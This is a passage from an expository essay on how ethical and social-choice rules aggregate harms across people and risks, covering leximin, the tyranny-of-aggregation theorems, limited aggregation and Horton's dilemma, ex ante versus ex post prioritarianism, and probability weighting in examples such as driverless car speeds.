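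The remaining response is to accept every comparison and give up transitivity. Norcross illustrates the consequences with a runaway trolley. The driver has three buttons. One leads to one death, another to a million broken legs and the third to ten billion headaches. If he does nothing, all three will happen. Suppose someone thinks the broken legs are worse than the death and the headaches are worse than the broken legs, but still thinks the death is worse than the headaches. They must say that every button is worse than one of the others, so the driver has no permissible option.

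Some philosophers argue that such cycles are real. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. The man gets $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he can never feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each move seems to make him better off, yet at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0. Norcross replies that because the man is silent at 0 and screaming at 1,000, some of the moves must have made him less comfortable, even if he couldn't tell which.

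Norcross adds that many people already accept deaths for small benefits when they support higher speed limits. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he also argues from small risks of death, which raises the separate question of how to count risk. His argument from the scale of injuries needs no assumption about risk, and each way of resisting it requires believing something at least as strange as its conclusion.

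### Absolute priority for the worst harmed

Minimax and leximin require sparing Jones, however large the audience, because they give the worst-harmed person absolute priority and never add the viewers' losses together.

The axiom behind this priority is Hammond equity, which applies when two options differ for only two people. If one of them is more harmed than the other under both options, then the option that is better for that person is at least as good overall. The transfer principle is much weaker because it applies only when the more harmed person gains as much as the other loses, whereas Hammond equity allows any loss that leaves the other person less harmed of the two. Sakamoto notes that adding Hammond equity to standard axioms is one established way to derive leximin.

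Although the axiom covers only two people, applying it repeatedly extends it to large groups. Option A from the seven-person example harms person 1 by 60 and nobody else. If person 1's harm falls by 0.1 and person 2's rises from 0 to 59, Hammond equity implies that the result is at least as good as A, because person 1 is still the more harmed of the two. Repeating this change with persons 3 to 7 in turn leaves person 1 with a harm of 59.4 and the other six with 59 each, so total harm rises from 60 to 413.4. By transitivity, this final result is also at least as good as A. The same method works for a million people if the reductions for person 1 are small enough.

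Leximin would therefore free Jones one second earlier even if this gave every viewer an hour of shocks almost as bad as his. Most people who agree with Scanlon about the football match would reject that. They want a rule under which trivial harms never add up to a grave one and a trivial benefit to the worst-harmed person doesn't justify grave harms to everyone else.

### The search for a middle way

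Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, proved that such a rule is much harder to find than it seems. Their theorem uses four familiar axioms, namely transitivity, weak Pareto, the transfer principle and replication invariance. It adds two modest conditions:

- Minimal aggregation: a small enough loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough.
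- Minimal non-aggregation: a large enough gain for the worst-off person, if that person is very badly off, justifies a small enough loss to any number of people who are well off.

No rule satisfies all six conditions. A rule that satisfies the four axioms and minimal non-aggregation must give full priority to the worst off, as minimax does, however many others suffer for it. If it satisfies minimal aggregation instead, it must let tiny gains for enough well-off people outweigh a large loss to the worst-off person.

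Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, illustrate the conflict with a short proof, which also works for harms on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose we accept two judgements. The first is that, in a group of five, it is worth raising one person's harm from 98 to 100 if this reduces the harm to each of the other four from 50 to 0. The second is that it is worth reducing the worst-harmed person's harm from 100 to 98, even if this adds 0.5 to the harm of each of the least-harmed people, however many there are.

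Suppose we copy the group of five 100 times. By replication invariance, the first judgement implies that harming 100 people by 100 and 400 people by 0 is better than harming 100 people by 98 and 400 people by 50. But we could start with the better outcome and relieve the 100 badly harmed people one at a time. Each relief reduces one person's harm to 98 and adds 0.5 to the harm of each of the 400, which is an improvement according to the second judgement. After 100 reliefs, 100 people have a harm of 98 and 400 have a harm of 50. A series of improvements has therefore led to the outcome that is worse according to the first judgement.

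In *The tyranny puzzle in social preferences*, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2015) prove that the dilemma is more severe than earlier work had recognised. Their version of the proof needs neither weak Pareto nor the transfer principle, and only the part of transitivity that rules out cycles. They also put the dilemma to people in a questionnaire.

Fleurbaey and colleagues show that we can't escape the problem by asking only which options are permissible, without ranking them, either. Suppose a planner can choose any of the 101 outcomes in the series. All of them are forbidden, each of the first 100 because the next one is available, and the last because the first is available.

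Familiar rules avoid the contradiction by violating different conditions. Leximin violates minimal aggregation. The sum rule and the power means with finite p violate minimal non-aggregation. A rule inspired by Scanlon and Thomas Nagel gives extra weight to losses of the worse off, then compares the largest weighted loss that any one person would suffer under each of two options. This rule violates transitivity and can produce cycles.

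The geometric Gini rule violates replication invariance. It is a rank-weighted rule that halves the weight at each step from the largest harm to the smallest, so for seven people the weights are 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The largest weight is greater than the other six combined, so reducing the largest harm by one unit justifies adding one unit to each of the others. In the seven-person example, A scores 3,840, B 3,200 and C 3,000, which makes C best. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling, though they allow that inequality might be more alarming in a large population, where more people are disadvantaged.

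Sakamoto objects that rules of this kind neglect nearly everyone in a large population, even if the weights fall slowly. He considers a million people and weights that fall by about 1 per cent at each step. Such a rule would leave 999,000 people at a well-being of 100 instead of 300 in order to raise the worst-off person from 90 to 100.

### Numbers or shares?

Sakamoto also proves that dropping replication invariance is not enough if a fixed number of people, such as three or a thousand, can always gain enough to justify a small loss to one person. This condition, which he calls quantitative aggregation, conflicts with minimal non-aggregation even if the only other requirements are transitivity and weak Pareto.

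His proof works with as few as 28 people. Suppose four of them each suffer a harm of 80 and the other 24 are unharmed. Again we accept two judgements. Reducing the worst-harmed person's harm by 10 is worth adding 2 to the harm of each of the least-harmed people, however many there are. And reducing three people's harm by 7 each is worth adding 6 to one other person's harm.

| Stage | Harm to each of the 4 | Harm to each of the 24 |
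|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 0 |
| After relieving the 4 in turn | 70 | 8 |
| After eight trades that favour the 24 | 82 | 1 |

We first relieve the four one at a time. Each step reduces one person's harm to 70 and adds 2 to the harm of each of the 24, which reaches 8 after four steps. We then apply the second judgement twice to each of the four. Each time, that person's harm rises by 6 and the harm of three of the 24 falls by 7 each, so the eight trades relieve each of the 24 exactly once. Everyone is now worse off than at the start, so by weak Pareto the result is worse, even though we accepted all twelve steps. Other figures would change only the number of people required for the proof.

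One response is to restrict the second judgement. Fleurbaey and colleagues observe that we might question a loss to someone desperately badly off if the people who gain are already doing very well. Sakamoto instead requires that a minimum share of the population gain, rather than a minimum number of people, and calls this ratio aggregation. If half of the 28 people had to gain from each trade, the eight trades would relieve the 24 of far more harm than the four reliefs had caused them, and the contradiction would disappear.

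He gives an example of a rule that satisfies both ratio aggregation and minimal non-aggregation. For harm, it works out as

score = λ × (total harm above a threshold) + (1 − λ) × (average harm)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the lowest score is best. Harm above the threshold counts in full however large the population is, while the effect of one person's lesser harm on the average shrinks as the population grows. With λ at 0.1 and the threshold at 50, the seven-person example gives 8.7 for A, 8.4 for B and 12.9 for C, so B is best.

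With the same settings, reducing a harm of 70 to 60 lowers the score by at least 1. Adding 1 to everybody else's small harm raises it by less than 0.9, even if there are billions of other people. The rule therefore protects people like Jones without giving them absolute priority. In a town of 1,000 people, for example, adding 1 to a grave harm is acceptable if at least 12 others have their small harms reduced by 10 each.

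But in a city of a million, about 11,000 people would have to gain that much to justify the same loss to one person. The verdict therefore depends partly on people the choice doesn't affect, as it does under the rank-weighted rules.

The rule also can't satisfy replication invariance. Suppose a town of 1,000 can reduce the harm to each of 999 residents by 10 if it adds 1 to the grave harm of the last. This trade lowers the score by 8.9, so the town should make it under the rule. But if a thousand identical towns make the same trade and we score them together, the score rises by 91, because the total of harms above the threshold is a thousand times larger while the average is the same as for one town. A national government using the rule would have to forbid a trade that each town, applying the rule separately, should make.

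Sakamoto worries instead that his rule could let small gains for many people outweigh a grave harm to one. His example is an imaginary country of a million people, named Omelas after the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery. With λ at 0.1, the rule would favor raising one person's harm from 50 to 100 if everyone else's fell by 6. He suggests limiting how much large gains can count, but concedes that gains for people who are already well off would then be worth almost nothing.

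### Counting only relevant harms

Limited aggregation adds harms up only if they are serious enough compared with the gravest harm at stake. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve developed an influential version, often called the relevance view. *The Relevance View* (Mann, 2026) explains that this version lets treating many broken fingers outweigh treating one broken arm. But under this view, no number of mild headaches can outweigh a death, because a headache is too minor to be relevant to a death.

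Steuwer explains Voorhoeve's reason for drawing the line this way. People may give their own interests some extra weight, but only up to a point. Someone who could either escape paraplegia or save a stranger's life may plausibly choose to escape paraplegia, so paraplegia is relevant to death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid their own mild headache. If we save the stranger, none of the people with headaches can reasonably complain, because each would have had to make the same choice, and grouping a million of them together does not create a valid complaint.

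This explanation is attractive because it considers people one at a time but still takes numbers into account. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, notes that theories which justify actions only by their implications for single individuals handle the headaches case well but have trouble explaining why we should save more lives rather than fewer. Under the relevance view, one death is always relevant to another, so we should save the larger number.

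For the seven-person example, a simple version of the rule counts a harm only if it is at least half as grave as the gravest harm across the two options being compared.

| Pair | Smallest harm that counts | Harm counted | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 30 | C 0, A 60 | C |
| A and B | 30 | A 60, B 65 | A |
| B and C | 17.5 | B 65, C 100 | B |

C is better than A, A is better than B, and B is better than C, so the rule produces a cycle. The four harms of 25 are too small to count against a harm of 60 but large enough to count against one of 35. Someone who starts with C and always moves to a better option will go to B, then to A, and then back to C.

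The rule also goes wrong when one option does both grave and lesser harms. Suppose C now harms person 1 by 60, in addition to harming persons 4 to 7 by 25 each. When we compare C with B, the gravest harm is now 60, so the harms of 25 no longer count. C scores 60 and B scores 65. B was the better option before C harmed person 1, but now C is better because it harms an additional person.

Steuwer credits Patrick Tomlin with discovering this problem. One could avoid it by comparing each harm with the gravest harm under the other option. The harms of 25 would then count again, because the gravest harm under B is 35. But a harm of 20 would count under C and not under B, where a harm would have to be at least half of 60 to count. Tomlin objects that a rule should give equal harms equal weight.

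### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argues that any form of limited aggregation has unacceptable results when the harms on each side are mixed. Hart restates the argument in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* using four kinds of harm: losing a finger, losing a limb, paraplegia and death. In this example, each harm is twice as bad as the one before it, and a harm counts against a worse one only if it is no more than two steps less severe. Four lost limbs therefore balance one death and five outweigh it, but no number of lost fingers can count against a death.

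Suppose a hospital can treat the patients in only one of two wards. Ward 1 has one dying patient, and ward 2 has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger. The hospital should choose ward 1. Then 100 patients facing paraplegia arrive in ward 1, and five patients who will each lose a limb arrive in ward 2.

Some versions of limited aggregation first weigh the five limbs against the life, and the limbs outweigh it. They then weigh the 1,000 fingers against the 100 cases of paraplegia. The fingers outweigh those cases, since 400 would be enough to balance them. On these versions, the hospital should therefore switch to ward 2, even though ward 1 has received more new patients, with worse injuries. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable rule can give this result.

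A rule that keeps choosing ward 1 has another problem. If the hospital had to choose only between the dying patient and the five limbs, it should save the limbs. If it had to choose only between the 100 patients facing paraplegia and the 1,000 fingers, it should save the fingers. Yet when these four groups make up the two wards, the rule chooses ward 1, which contains the dying patient and the patients facing paraplegia.

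Hart replies that no form of limited aggregation can avoid this. The same four groups can be paired differently, with the dying patient against the 1,000 fingers and the 100 patients facing paraplegia against the five limbs. Ward 1 then wins both comparisons. Whichever ward the hospital chooses, its decision conflicts with one of the two sets of separate comparisons. Steuwer gives a similar proof with different numbers.

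#### Do the replies work?

Hart thinks the conflict is acceptable because harms can affect each other's relevance. He compares it to a football team that has the better player in every position but loses because the other team plays better together. In the hospital, the fingers count against paraplegia when nobody is dying, but may not count once a dying patient is on the other side.

Hart suggests matching each harm with the closest relevant harm on the opposing side. The five lost limbs are closer to paraplegia than to death, so the hospital weighs them against the 100 cases of paraplegia, which outweigh them. This leaves nothing that can outweigh the death, and the hospital treats ward 1. Hart thinks this also gives patients a better explanation, because telling someone about to lose a limb that the hospital is preventing paraplegia is more respectful than telling someone facing paraplegia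 that it is saving fingers.

Steuwer's rule starts with the gravest harm and balances it against relevant harms on the other side, then works downwards. He also gives a veto to anyone with a grave harm who would go untreated because of harms too minor to be relevant to it. Without the veto, the harms to limbs in the hospital case would balance the death, and the harms to fingers would then favour ward 2. The dying patient can veto a decision made on that basis, so the hospital again treats ward 1.

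A drawback of the veto is that adding the same kind of patient to both groups can change which group wins, as one of Steuwer's own cases shows. He assumes that ten mild impairments balance one moderate impairment and that ten moderate impairments balance a severe one. Mild impairments count against moderate ones but not against severe ones. Group A has one severe and 11 mild impairments, and group B has 11 moderate ones. Ten of the moderate impairments balance the severe one, ten mild ones balance the remaining moderate one, and the last mild one decides for A. If we add one patient with a severe impairment to each group, the new patient in B can veto the mild impairments, and B wins.

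Adding the same harm to both sides has therefore changed the decision, which separability forbids. Steuwer accepts this because the new patient in B is owed a justification that doesn't appeal to mild impairments. Hart argues that a version of the objection about new patients arriving in the two wards still applies to Steuwer's view. Hart's own rule has the advantage of avoiding that objection, though he leaves much of the rule's detail and defence to other work.

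Horton gives another argument against letting separate and combined choices differ. Suppose you can press one of two buttons on your left, to save either the dying patient or the five limbs, and one of two on your right, to save either the 100 patients from paraplegia or the 1,000 fingers. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you make two separate choices and save the limbs and the fingers. If your arms are slightly longer, you make one combined choice and may save the dying patient and the 100 patients instead. It seems absurd for the length of your arms to matter.

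Hart answers that if you can press any button on the left with any button on the right, these are separate choices, even if you make them at the same moment. They become one choice only if saving one group limits which others you can save, as in the hospital, where treating a ward means treating everyone in it. This handles the button case, but it makes the result depend on how an institution groups its decisions. Most decisions made from a shared budget constrain each other to some degree, and Hart says only that the connection must be strong enough.

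These replies also don't resolve the cycle among A, B and C, because they concern choices between two groups. Mann argues that the relevance view can give plausible guidance in choices among more than two options only if its reasons are "binary contrastive", meaning that they favour one option over a particular alternative, not an option on its own. The four harms of 25 would then be a reason to choose B over C but not to choose A over C. This explains the three comparisons, but someone choosing among all three options still needs a way to combine those comparisons.

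One could instead measure every harm against the gravest harm under any available option. With A, B and C all available, only harms of at least 30 would count, so C would score 0 and be best. If A were removed, harms of 17.5 or more would count and B would be best. Whoever draws up the list of options could therefore get B chosen instead of C by leaving out A, even though A would not have been chosen.

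## How should a rule count risks of harm?

Most decisions only change people's chances of being harmed, so a rule has to combine harms across possible outcomes as well as across people. It can do this in either order. An ex ante rule first evaluates each person's prospects, then combines these evaluations across people. An ex post rule first evaluates how bad each possible outcome would be overall, then averages across outcomes, weighted by probability. The order makes no difference under the sum rule, but it does under most other rules.

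The table below compares the two coin tosses from Harsanyi's proof, now with death as the harm, to a policy whose victim is identified in advance.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Named victim | Ann dies | Ann dies |
| Lottery | Ann dies | Bob dies |
| Shared fate | Both die | Nobody dies |

Each policy has one expected death, so they are equally bad under the sum rule. But people may have other reasons for preferring one of them. A concern for fair chances, which Diamond thought Harsanyi had overlooked, counts against the named victim policy, because only that policy gives Ann and Bob different risks. A concern for equal outcomes favours shared fate, the only policy under which Ann and Bob always live or die together. A concern to avoid catastrophe counts against shared fate, because only that policy can kill them both.

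Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, compares three-person versions of these policies in an example about contaminated food, and adds a fourth possible concern, sparing people from living with uncertainty. This favours the named victim policy, because Ann and Bob both know what will happen to them. Bovens accepts that this seems inhumane when the victim dies of food poisoning. But fair chances can be a poor guide too. A reliable entrance exam will certainly reject the weakest of three candidates, while an unreliable one gives all three some chance of failing, and hardly anyone would prefer the unreliable exam for that reason.

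Fair chances also raise a puzzle about timing. Once the coin has landed heads, Ann is in the same position as under the named victim policy. If a toss is better than a named victim, it seems we should toss again. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, cites a reply by the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who let decisions depend on the past. On their view, nobody owes Ann another toss because she has already had her chance.

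The philosopher John Broome suggests a different way to account for fairness, which is to count unfairness as part of the harm. His reason is that dying after a fair lottery is not quite the same outcome as dying without one. If death is a harm of 100 and having had no fair chance adds 5, the named victim policy does a harm of 105 and the lottery 100. An ex post rule can then rank the lottery higher, but somebody has to decide how bad the unfairness is.

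### Equal risks and large accidents

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that the aims of giving people fair chances and avoiding catastrophe conflict if people's risks are independent and only the number of deaths matters. This holds even though each aim favours the lottery over at least one other policy.

Let D(1) be how bad one death is and D(2) how bad two are, with no deaths counting as 0. If Ann's risk of death is p, Bob's is q and the two are independent, the expected badness is

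(p + q) × D(1) + pq × (D(2) − 2D(1))

If Ann's risk falls from 90 to 50 per cent and Bob's rises from 10 to 50 per cent, their risks become equal but the sum doesn't change. The first term therefore stays the same, while the chance that both die, pq, rises from 9 to 25 per cent. Anyone who considers this an improvement must think that D(2) is less than twice D(1), so that the second death matters less than the first. They must then also think that shared fate, which has a badness of half D(2), is better than one certain death. The same reasoning applies when some number of other people are sure to die as well, so each further death must count for less than the one before, which is the opposite of what someone who wants to avoid catastrophes believes.

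The assumption that only the number of deaths matters is very strong. It implies that the named victim policy and the lottery are equally good, because each kills one person. Someone who thinks the lottery is better because it is fairer has already rejected that assumption, and can want equal risks without thinking that a second death matters less than the first.

The effect of equalising risks also depends on whether they are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same average but is more spread out. They prove that equalising two people's risks always makes the distribution more catastrophic if all the risks are independent before and after the change. For example, if Ann has a 50 per cent risk of death and Bob has a 25 per cent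 risk, the probability that both die is 12.5 per cent. Giving each of them a 37.5 per cent risk raises that probability to about 14 per cent if the risks stay independent. But it would fall to zero if the policy ensured that at most one of them died, and rise to 37.5 per cent if the policy ensured that they either both died or both survived.

Bernard and colleagues point out that hurricanes, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents endanger many people at once. A regulator should therefore check how risks are connected before concluding that distributing risk more fairly must lead to larger accidents. For example, moving a chemical plant away from a town and spreading its work over several smaller sites might equalise people's risks and reduce the chance of a disaster.

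People don't seem to share the preference in Keeney's theorem. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, a technical note from 1982, compares the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N people with an independent 1 in N risk of death for each person. With 1,000 people, independent risks give a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and an 8 per cent chance that three or more do. The results suggest that most people prefer the certain loss. They may still care about fairness, because if nobody knows who the victim will be, everyone may face the same risk either way. Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, find that both equal risks and equal outcomes matter when people judge how fair a policy is.

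### Priority before or after the outcome

When harms are uncertain, prioritarians must decide whether to give priority to the people with the worst prospects or to the people who end up worst off. If the rule is to sum the squares of harms, the ex ante version squares each person's expected harm and adds the results, while the ex post version adds the squared harms within each outcome and then takes the probability-weighted average across outcomes.

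A fourth policy illustrates the difference. It is certain to injure both Ann and Bob, with a harm of 55 each. If a half chance of death is as bad for each of them as a certain harm of 50, both would prefer the coin toss to the injury.

| Policy | Ex ante | Ex post | Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70.7 |
| Lottery | **5,000** | 10,000 | 70.7 |
| Shared fate | **5,000** | 10,000 | **50** |
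| Certain injury | 6,050 | **6,050** | 55 |

The ex post version treats the first three policies alike, just as the sum rule does. Squaring raises the score for every death by the same factor, so it makes no difference when everyone either dies or escapes unharmed. A planner could therefore use the ex ante version to choose among these three without contradicting the ex post version. *Evaluating life or death prospects*, by Bovens and Fleurbaey, reports that it is easier to satisfy both kinds of aim when the only outcomes are life and death. The two versions conflict once lesser harms are possible.

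An online essay, *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests*, defends the ex ante version because it lets people make their own trade-offs. On this view, people may risk great suffering for great happiness in their own lives, but nobody may make one person suffer greatly just to make another very happy. The ex ante version makes this distinction by counting risks within a life at their expected value and giving priority only between lives.

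The drawback is that a planner who chooses the lottery over the certain injury knows in advance that they will judge the result to be worse. The lottery is better ex ante, with a score of 5,000 against 6,050. But whichever way the coin lands, one person will be dead and the other unharmed, which the same rule scores at 10,000. Fleurbaey gives the example of a changing climate that will harm either the tropics or the far north and south and benefit the other. If everyone's average prospects stay the same, the change is harmless ex ante, even though it is certain to make well-being much more unequal.

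The ex post version wrongly favours the certain injury over shared fate, which Ann and Bob both prefer. It makes the planner more cautious than either of them wants to be. A concern for inequality can't justify overruling them, because they end up equal in every outcome.

#### Fleurbaey's compromise

Fleurbaey avoids both problems by asking, for each outcome, what level of harm would be just as bad if everyone suffered it. He then averages these levels over the outcomes. When harms are squared, this level is the power mean with p = 2, so one death among two people is as bad as harming both by 70.7. Taking the root changes the ranking. Shared fate now scores 50, the average of 100 for two deaths and 0 for none, so it is better than the certain injury. The lottery scores 70.7, so it is worse than the injury.

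He derives rules of this kind from two main requirements. The first is that one policy is worse than another if it leads to a worse result however chance turns out. The second is that if everyone always ends up equal, the planner must go by the expected harm they all share. The first requirement lets us replace each outcome with an equally bad one in which everyone suffers the same harm. Everyone then faces the same gamble, and by the second requirement only its expected value matters. The argument also assumes that, when there is no risk, an option that is better for everyone is better overall.

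The rule still goes against what Ann and Bob both prefer when it favours the certain injury over the lottery. Fleurbaey defends this on the grounds that they agree only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, one of them would object strongly to the lottery. The planner doesn't know which one, but does know that the lottery will kill one and leave the other unharmed, and an impartial judge needs to know no more than that. If they were sure to share the same fate, knowing how the coin will land would never set them against each other. This seems a good reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles that are sure to create losers, although it won't persuade someone who thinks adults may accept a fair lottery.

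Shared fate is the best of the four policies under this rule, even though it is the most catastrophic. Fleurbaey thinks catastrophes seem worse than the number of victims would suggest mainly because they threaten later generations. Those generations belong in the harm profile, and once they are included, he sees no reason for further caution.

In large populations, however, the squared version takes this much too far. Among a million people, one death scores 0.1 and 100 deaths score only 1, because the score grows with the square root of the number of deaths. A 9 per cent chance of 100 deaths scores 0.09, so it counts as better than one certain death, even though it means nine expected deaths. Rank-weighted rules also meet Fleurbaey's requirements and avoid this problem. With odd numbers as weights, 100 deaths in a million are almost exactly 100 times as bad as one. Fleurbaey proves that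 rank-weighted rules are the only continuous, anonymous rules of his kind that also follow people's own expected harms whenever chance can't change who is worse off than whom.

A more serious problem is the loss of separability. Suppose Ann can have either the certain injury or the coin toss between death and no harm, while Bob has a harm of 50 in any case. Ann prefers the toss. If she were alone, the toss would also be better under Fleurbaey's rule with squares, because it would have a harm score of 50 and the injury 55. With Bob included, the toss scores 57.2 and the injury 52.6, so under the rule the planner should injure Ann for certain because of Bob, whom the decision doesn't affect.

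The unaffected people could even be dead. Fleurbaey points out that a planner using such a rule for the whole of humanity would have to know how well past generations lived before deciding what risks future ones should take. Leaving the dead out makes the verdict depend on when the planner makes it. He also proves that rules of this kind can't avoid the problem while remaining averse to inequality. If the planner must follow the shared interest of any group whose members all face the same risk, as long as everyone else's harm is certain and unaffected, the only such rule left is a weighted sum of expected harms, apart from ties. Fleurbaey thus reaches Harsanyi's conclusion from weaker premises, and his argument for adding harms is probably better than Harsanyi's.

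### Small risks of death under limited aggregation

Limited aggregation needs a way to judge how serious a risk is, because it counts only harms that are serious enough. Suppose a million people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, ten others are certain to die, and a government can protect only one of the two groups. Protecting the million would prevent 100 expected deaths, but the government can't apply limited aggregation without first deciding whether a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is a grave harm or a trivial one.

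An ex ante version multiplies the harm by its probability. On a scale where death is 100, each of the million has an expected harm of 0.01, which is far too small to count against a certain death, so the government should save the ten. But if the million people's risks are independent, about 100 of them will almost certainly die, and the government doesn't know which ones. If someone gave it a list of their names, those 100 people would face certain death and outweigh the ten. This version therefore gives extreme priority to victims who can be identified in advance, and would let 100 unknown people die to save one known person.

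An ex post version evaluates the deaths in each outcome. With independent risks, it can count the 100 deaths that are almost sure to happen. But suppose the danger is a single explosion that will kill either all million people or nobody. Every death then occurs only in an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and common ex post versions discount the deaths until none counts. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so it is strange that the strength of their claim depends on whether their neighbours would die with them. It is also hard to say whose claim this version counts when the risks are independent. It combines small risks to different people into one strong claim on behalf of whoever turns out to die, although limited aggregation was attractive partly because it considered people one at a time.

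A better answer separates whether a claim is relevant from how much it weighs, which these versions treat as one question. Relevance can depend on how grave the harm would be if it happened, while weight depends on how likely the harm is. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death is then relevant, but has a ten-thousandth of the weight of a certain death. The million people's claims together have the weight of 100 certain deaths, so the government should protect them, whether or not their risks are independent. A small risk of a headache would still not count against a death.

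This version handles the choice between the two groups well, but it conflicts with how people treat small risks in their own lives. Many people would accept a one in a million risk of death to get rid of a headache, as they do when they drive to a pharmacy. Suppose five million people each have a headache and face a risk of that size. Under this version, removing the risk is better than preventing one death, because it prevents five expected deaths, and preventing one death is better than curing all the headaches. Yet each of the five million would rather have the headache cured than the risk removed. A planner who accepts all three judgements ranks the options in a cycle, and one who removes the risks instead of the headaches goes against the preference of everyone affected.

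### How large a risk seems

Norcross described much the same circle when he compared headaches, small risks and one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that he uses different examples for different steps. He imagines five million people driving out to buy medicine to show that the headaches are worse than the risks, and poisonous gas threatening five million people in a city to show that the risks are worse than one death. They say people treat the danger of driving as zero because they drive every day, but exaggerate the danger of gas because it is unfamiliar and frightening. On this explanation there is no circle, because the two steps involve different risks.

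This explains how somebody could sincerely make all three comparisons, but doesn't justify making all three. Both examples have five expected deaths. A planner who knows this, and has no other reason to treat driving and gas differently, still has to give up one of the comparisons.

Beckers and colleagues describe such reactions with a weighting function w, an idea from behavioural economics. It replaces each probability p with w(p), which is how large the probability seems. In many experiments people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. One simple function with this pattern is

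w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p))

The function leaves probabilities of 0, 1 and about 0.37 unchanged, raises those below 0.37 and lowers those above it. The economist Drazen Prelec derived a family of functions that includes this one from axioms about choices between gambles.

#### Why a few people bear the risk

In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) ask which way of spreading a fixed expected harm would seem least harmful. If exactly one of 100 people must be harmed, for example, we can add up how large each person's risk seems under the function above.

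| People who share the risk | Risk to each | Weighted risk to each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.43 | **0.87** |
| 3 | 33% | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.12 | 11.7 |

A coin toss between two people has the lowest total perceived harm. Heidari and colleagues prove that this holds however many other people could share the risk, and for every function in a family that includes this one. Small risks seem larger than they are, so combining several into one bigger risk reduces the total. Combining large risks has the opposite effect, because reducing a certain harm to an even chance makes it seem less than half as bad. In general, minimising perceived harm leaves most people with no risk, and the number who bear a substantial risk has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size.

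Heidari and colleagues find several real policies that look like this. The United States once left men uncertain, from the age of 18 until they turned 26, about whether they would be drafted. It later introduced priority years, which put 20-year-olds first and gave everyone else a lower risk. For a time, some American states gave lethal injections using two sets of syringes operated by two people. A computer chose which set to use and then deleted the record, so each operator had a 50 per cent chance of having killed the prisoner. Another part of the explanation is that people are especially troubled by harm to an identified victim, which makes the first row of the table unattractive too.

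They offer all this as a description of policies, not as advice. A planner who minimised perceived harm would prefer a coin toss between two people to a lottery among all 100, although the lottery does the same harm and spreads the risk more fairly. Worrying about a risk can itself be a harm, as it was for the men waiting to be drafted. In that case the worry belongs in the harm profile, and someone should try to measure its size. A weighting function fitted to people's choices between gambles doesn't measure it.

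#### The car that drives at the speed limit

Beckers and colleagues also use weighting to explain why people want driverless cars to drive at the speed limit, even after learning that a slower speed would halve the number of fatal crashes. In their example, a quick and safe trip has a value of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9 and a fatal crash minus 1,000,000. In almost every trip, the passenger is safe at either speed. There is a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of a crash only at the higher speed, and the same chance of a crash at both speeds.

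If the quick trip is the baseline and we count only harm that the other speed would have avoided, the expected harm per trip is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so driving slower is better. But if people treat a 1 in 2,000,000 chance as zero, driving at the limit does no weighted harm, while driving slower still does 0.1. Driving at the limit is then better, which is the preference Beckers and colleagues want to explain.

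This is a plausible psychological explanation. Most drivers have never had a serious crash, and Beckers and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to underweight rare events when they judge from experience, unless they have recently suffered one. But people would have the same preference without any weighting if they valued their time more. If the slower trip were worth less than 0.5 instead of 0.9, driving at the limit would do less expected harm. We can't tell from the preference alone which explanation is right.

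Ignoring the risk is much harder to defend as a rule for the manufacturer. Over 100 million trips, a risk of 1 in 2,000,000 per trip means 50 avoidable deaths. Using the example's values, the total harm from these deaths is about 50 million, compared with 10 million from driving more slowly. The chance that no such deaths occur is practically zero. Even a single passenger who makes 1,000 trips a year for 50 years has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying in a crash that the slower speed would have prevented, and people who ignore the risk of one trip might not ignore a risk that large.

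People's reactions to risk can also lead to deaths when they exaggerate it. Beckers and colleagues mention the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which led to a significant increase in deaths. A planner can fit a weighting function to overreaction or underreaction afterwards, by making w(p) larger or smaller than p, but that is no reason to share the mistake.

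#### Dividing a risk into pieces

The formula that Beckers and colleagues use also has a technical problem. It multiplies the harm in each possible situation by the weighted probability of that situation and adds up the results, so the total depends on how finely someone divides the situations.

Suppose a journey carries a 1 per cent risk of death. If we treat all the fatal crashes as one situation, the risk has a weight of 0.117 under the function above. If we divide them into ten equally likely kinds, by where on the route they happen, each has a probability of 0.1 per cent and a weight of 0.072, so the total rises to 0.72. With 100 kinds, the total is 4.8, so changing only how we describe the journey can make a 1 per cent risk of death count as almost five times as bad as certain death.

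If the function ignores tiny probabilities, the error goes the other way. Dividing the same 1 per cent risk into 20,000 equally likely kinds of crash gives each a probability of 1 in 2,000,000, so the function ignores the whole risk. It can also ignore the time lost in the slower car if we divide the safe trips finely enough by weather, traffic and minute of departure. A manufacturer could then get almost any result it wanted by choosing how its engineers set up the model.

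Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, avoids this by weighting cumulative probabilities. We list the possible harms from worst to mildest, and the weight of each is

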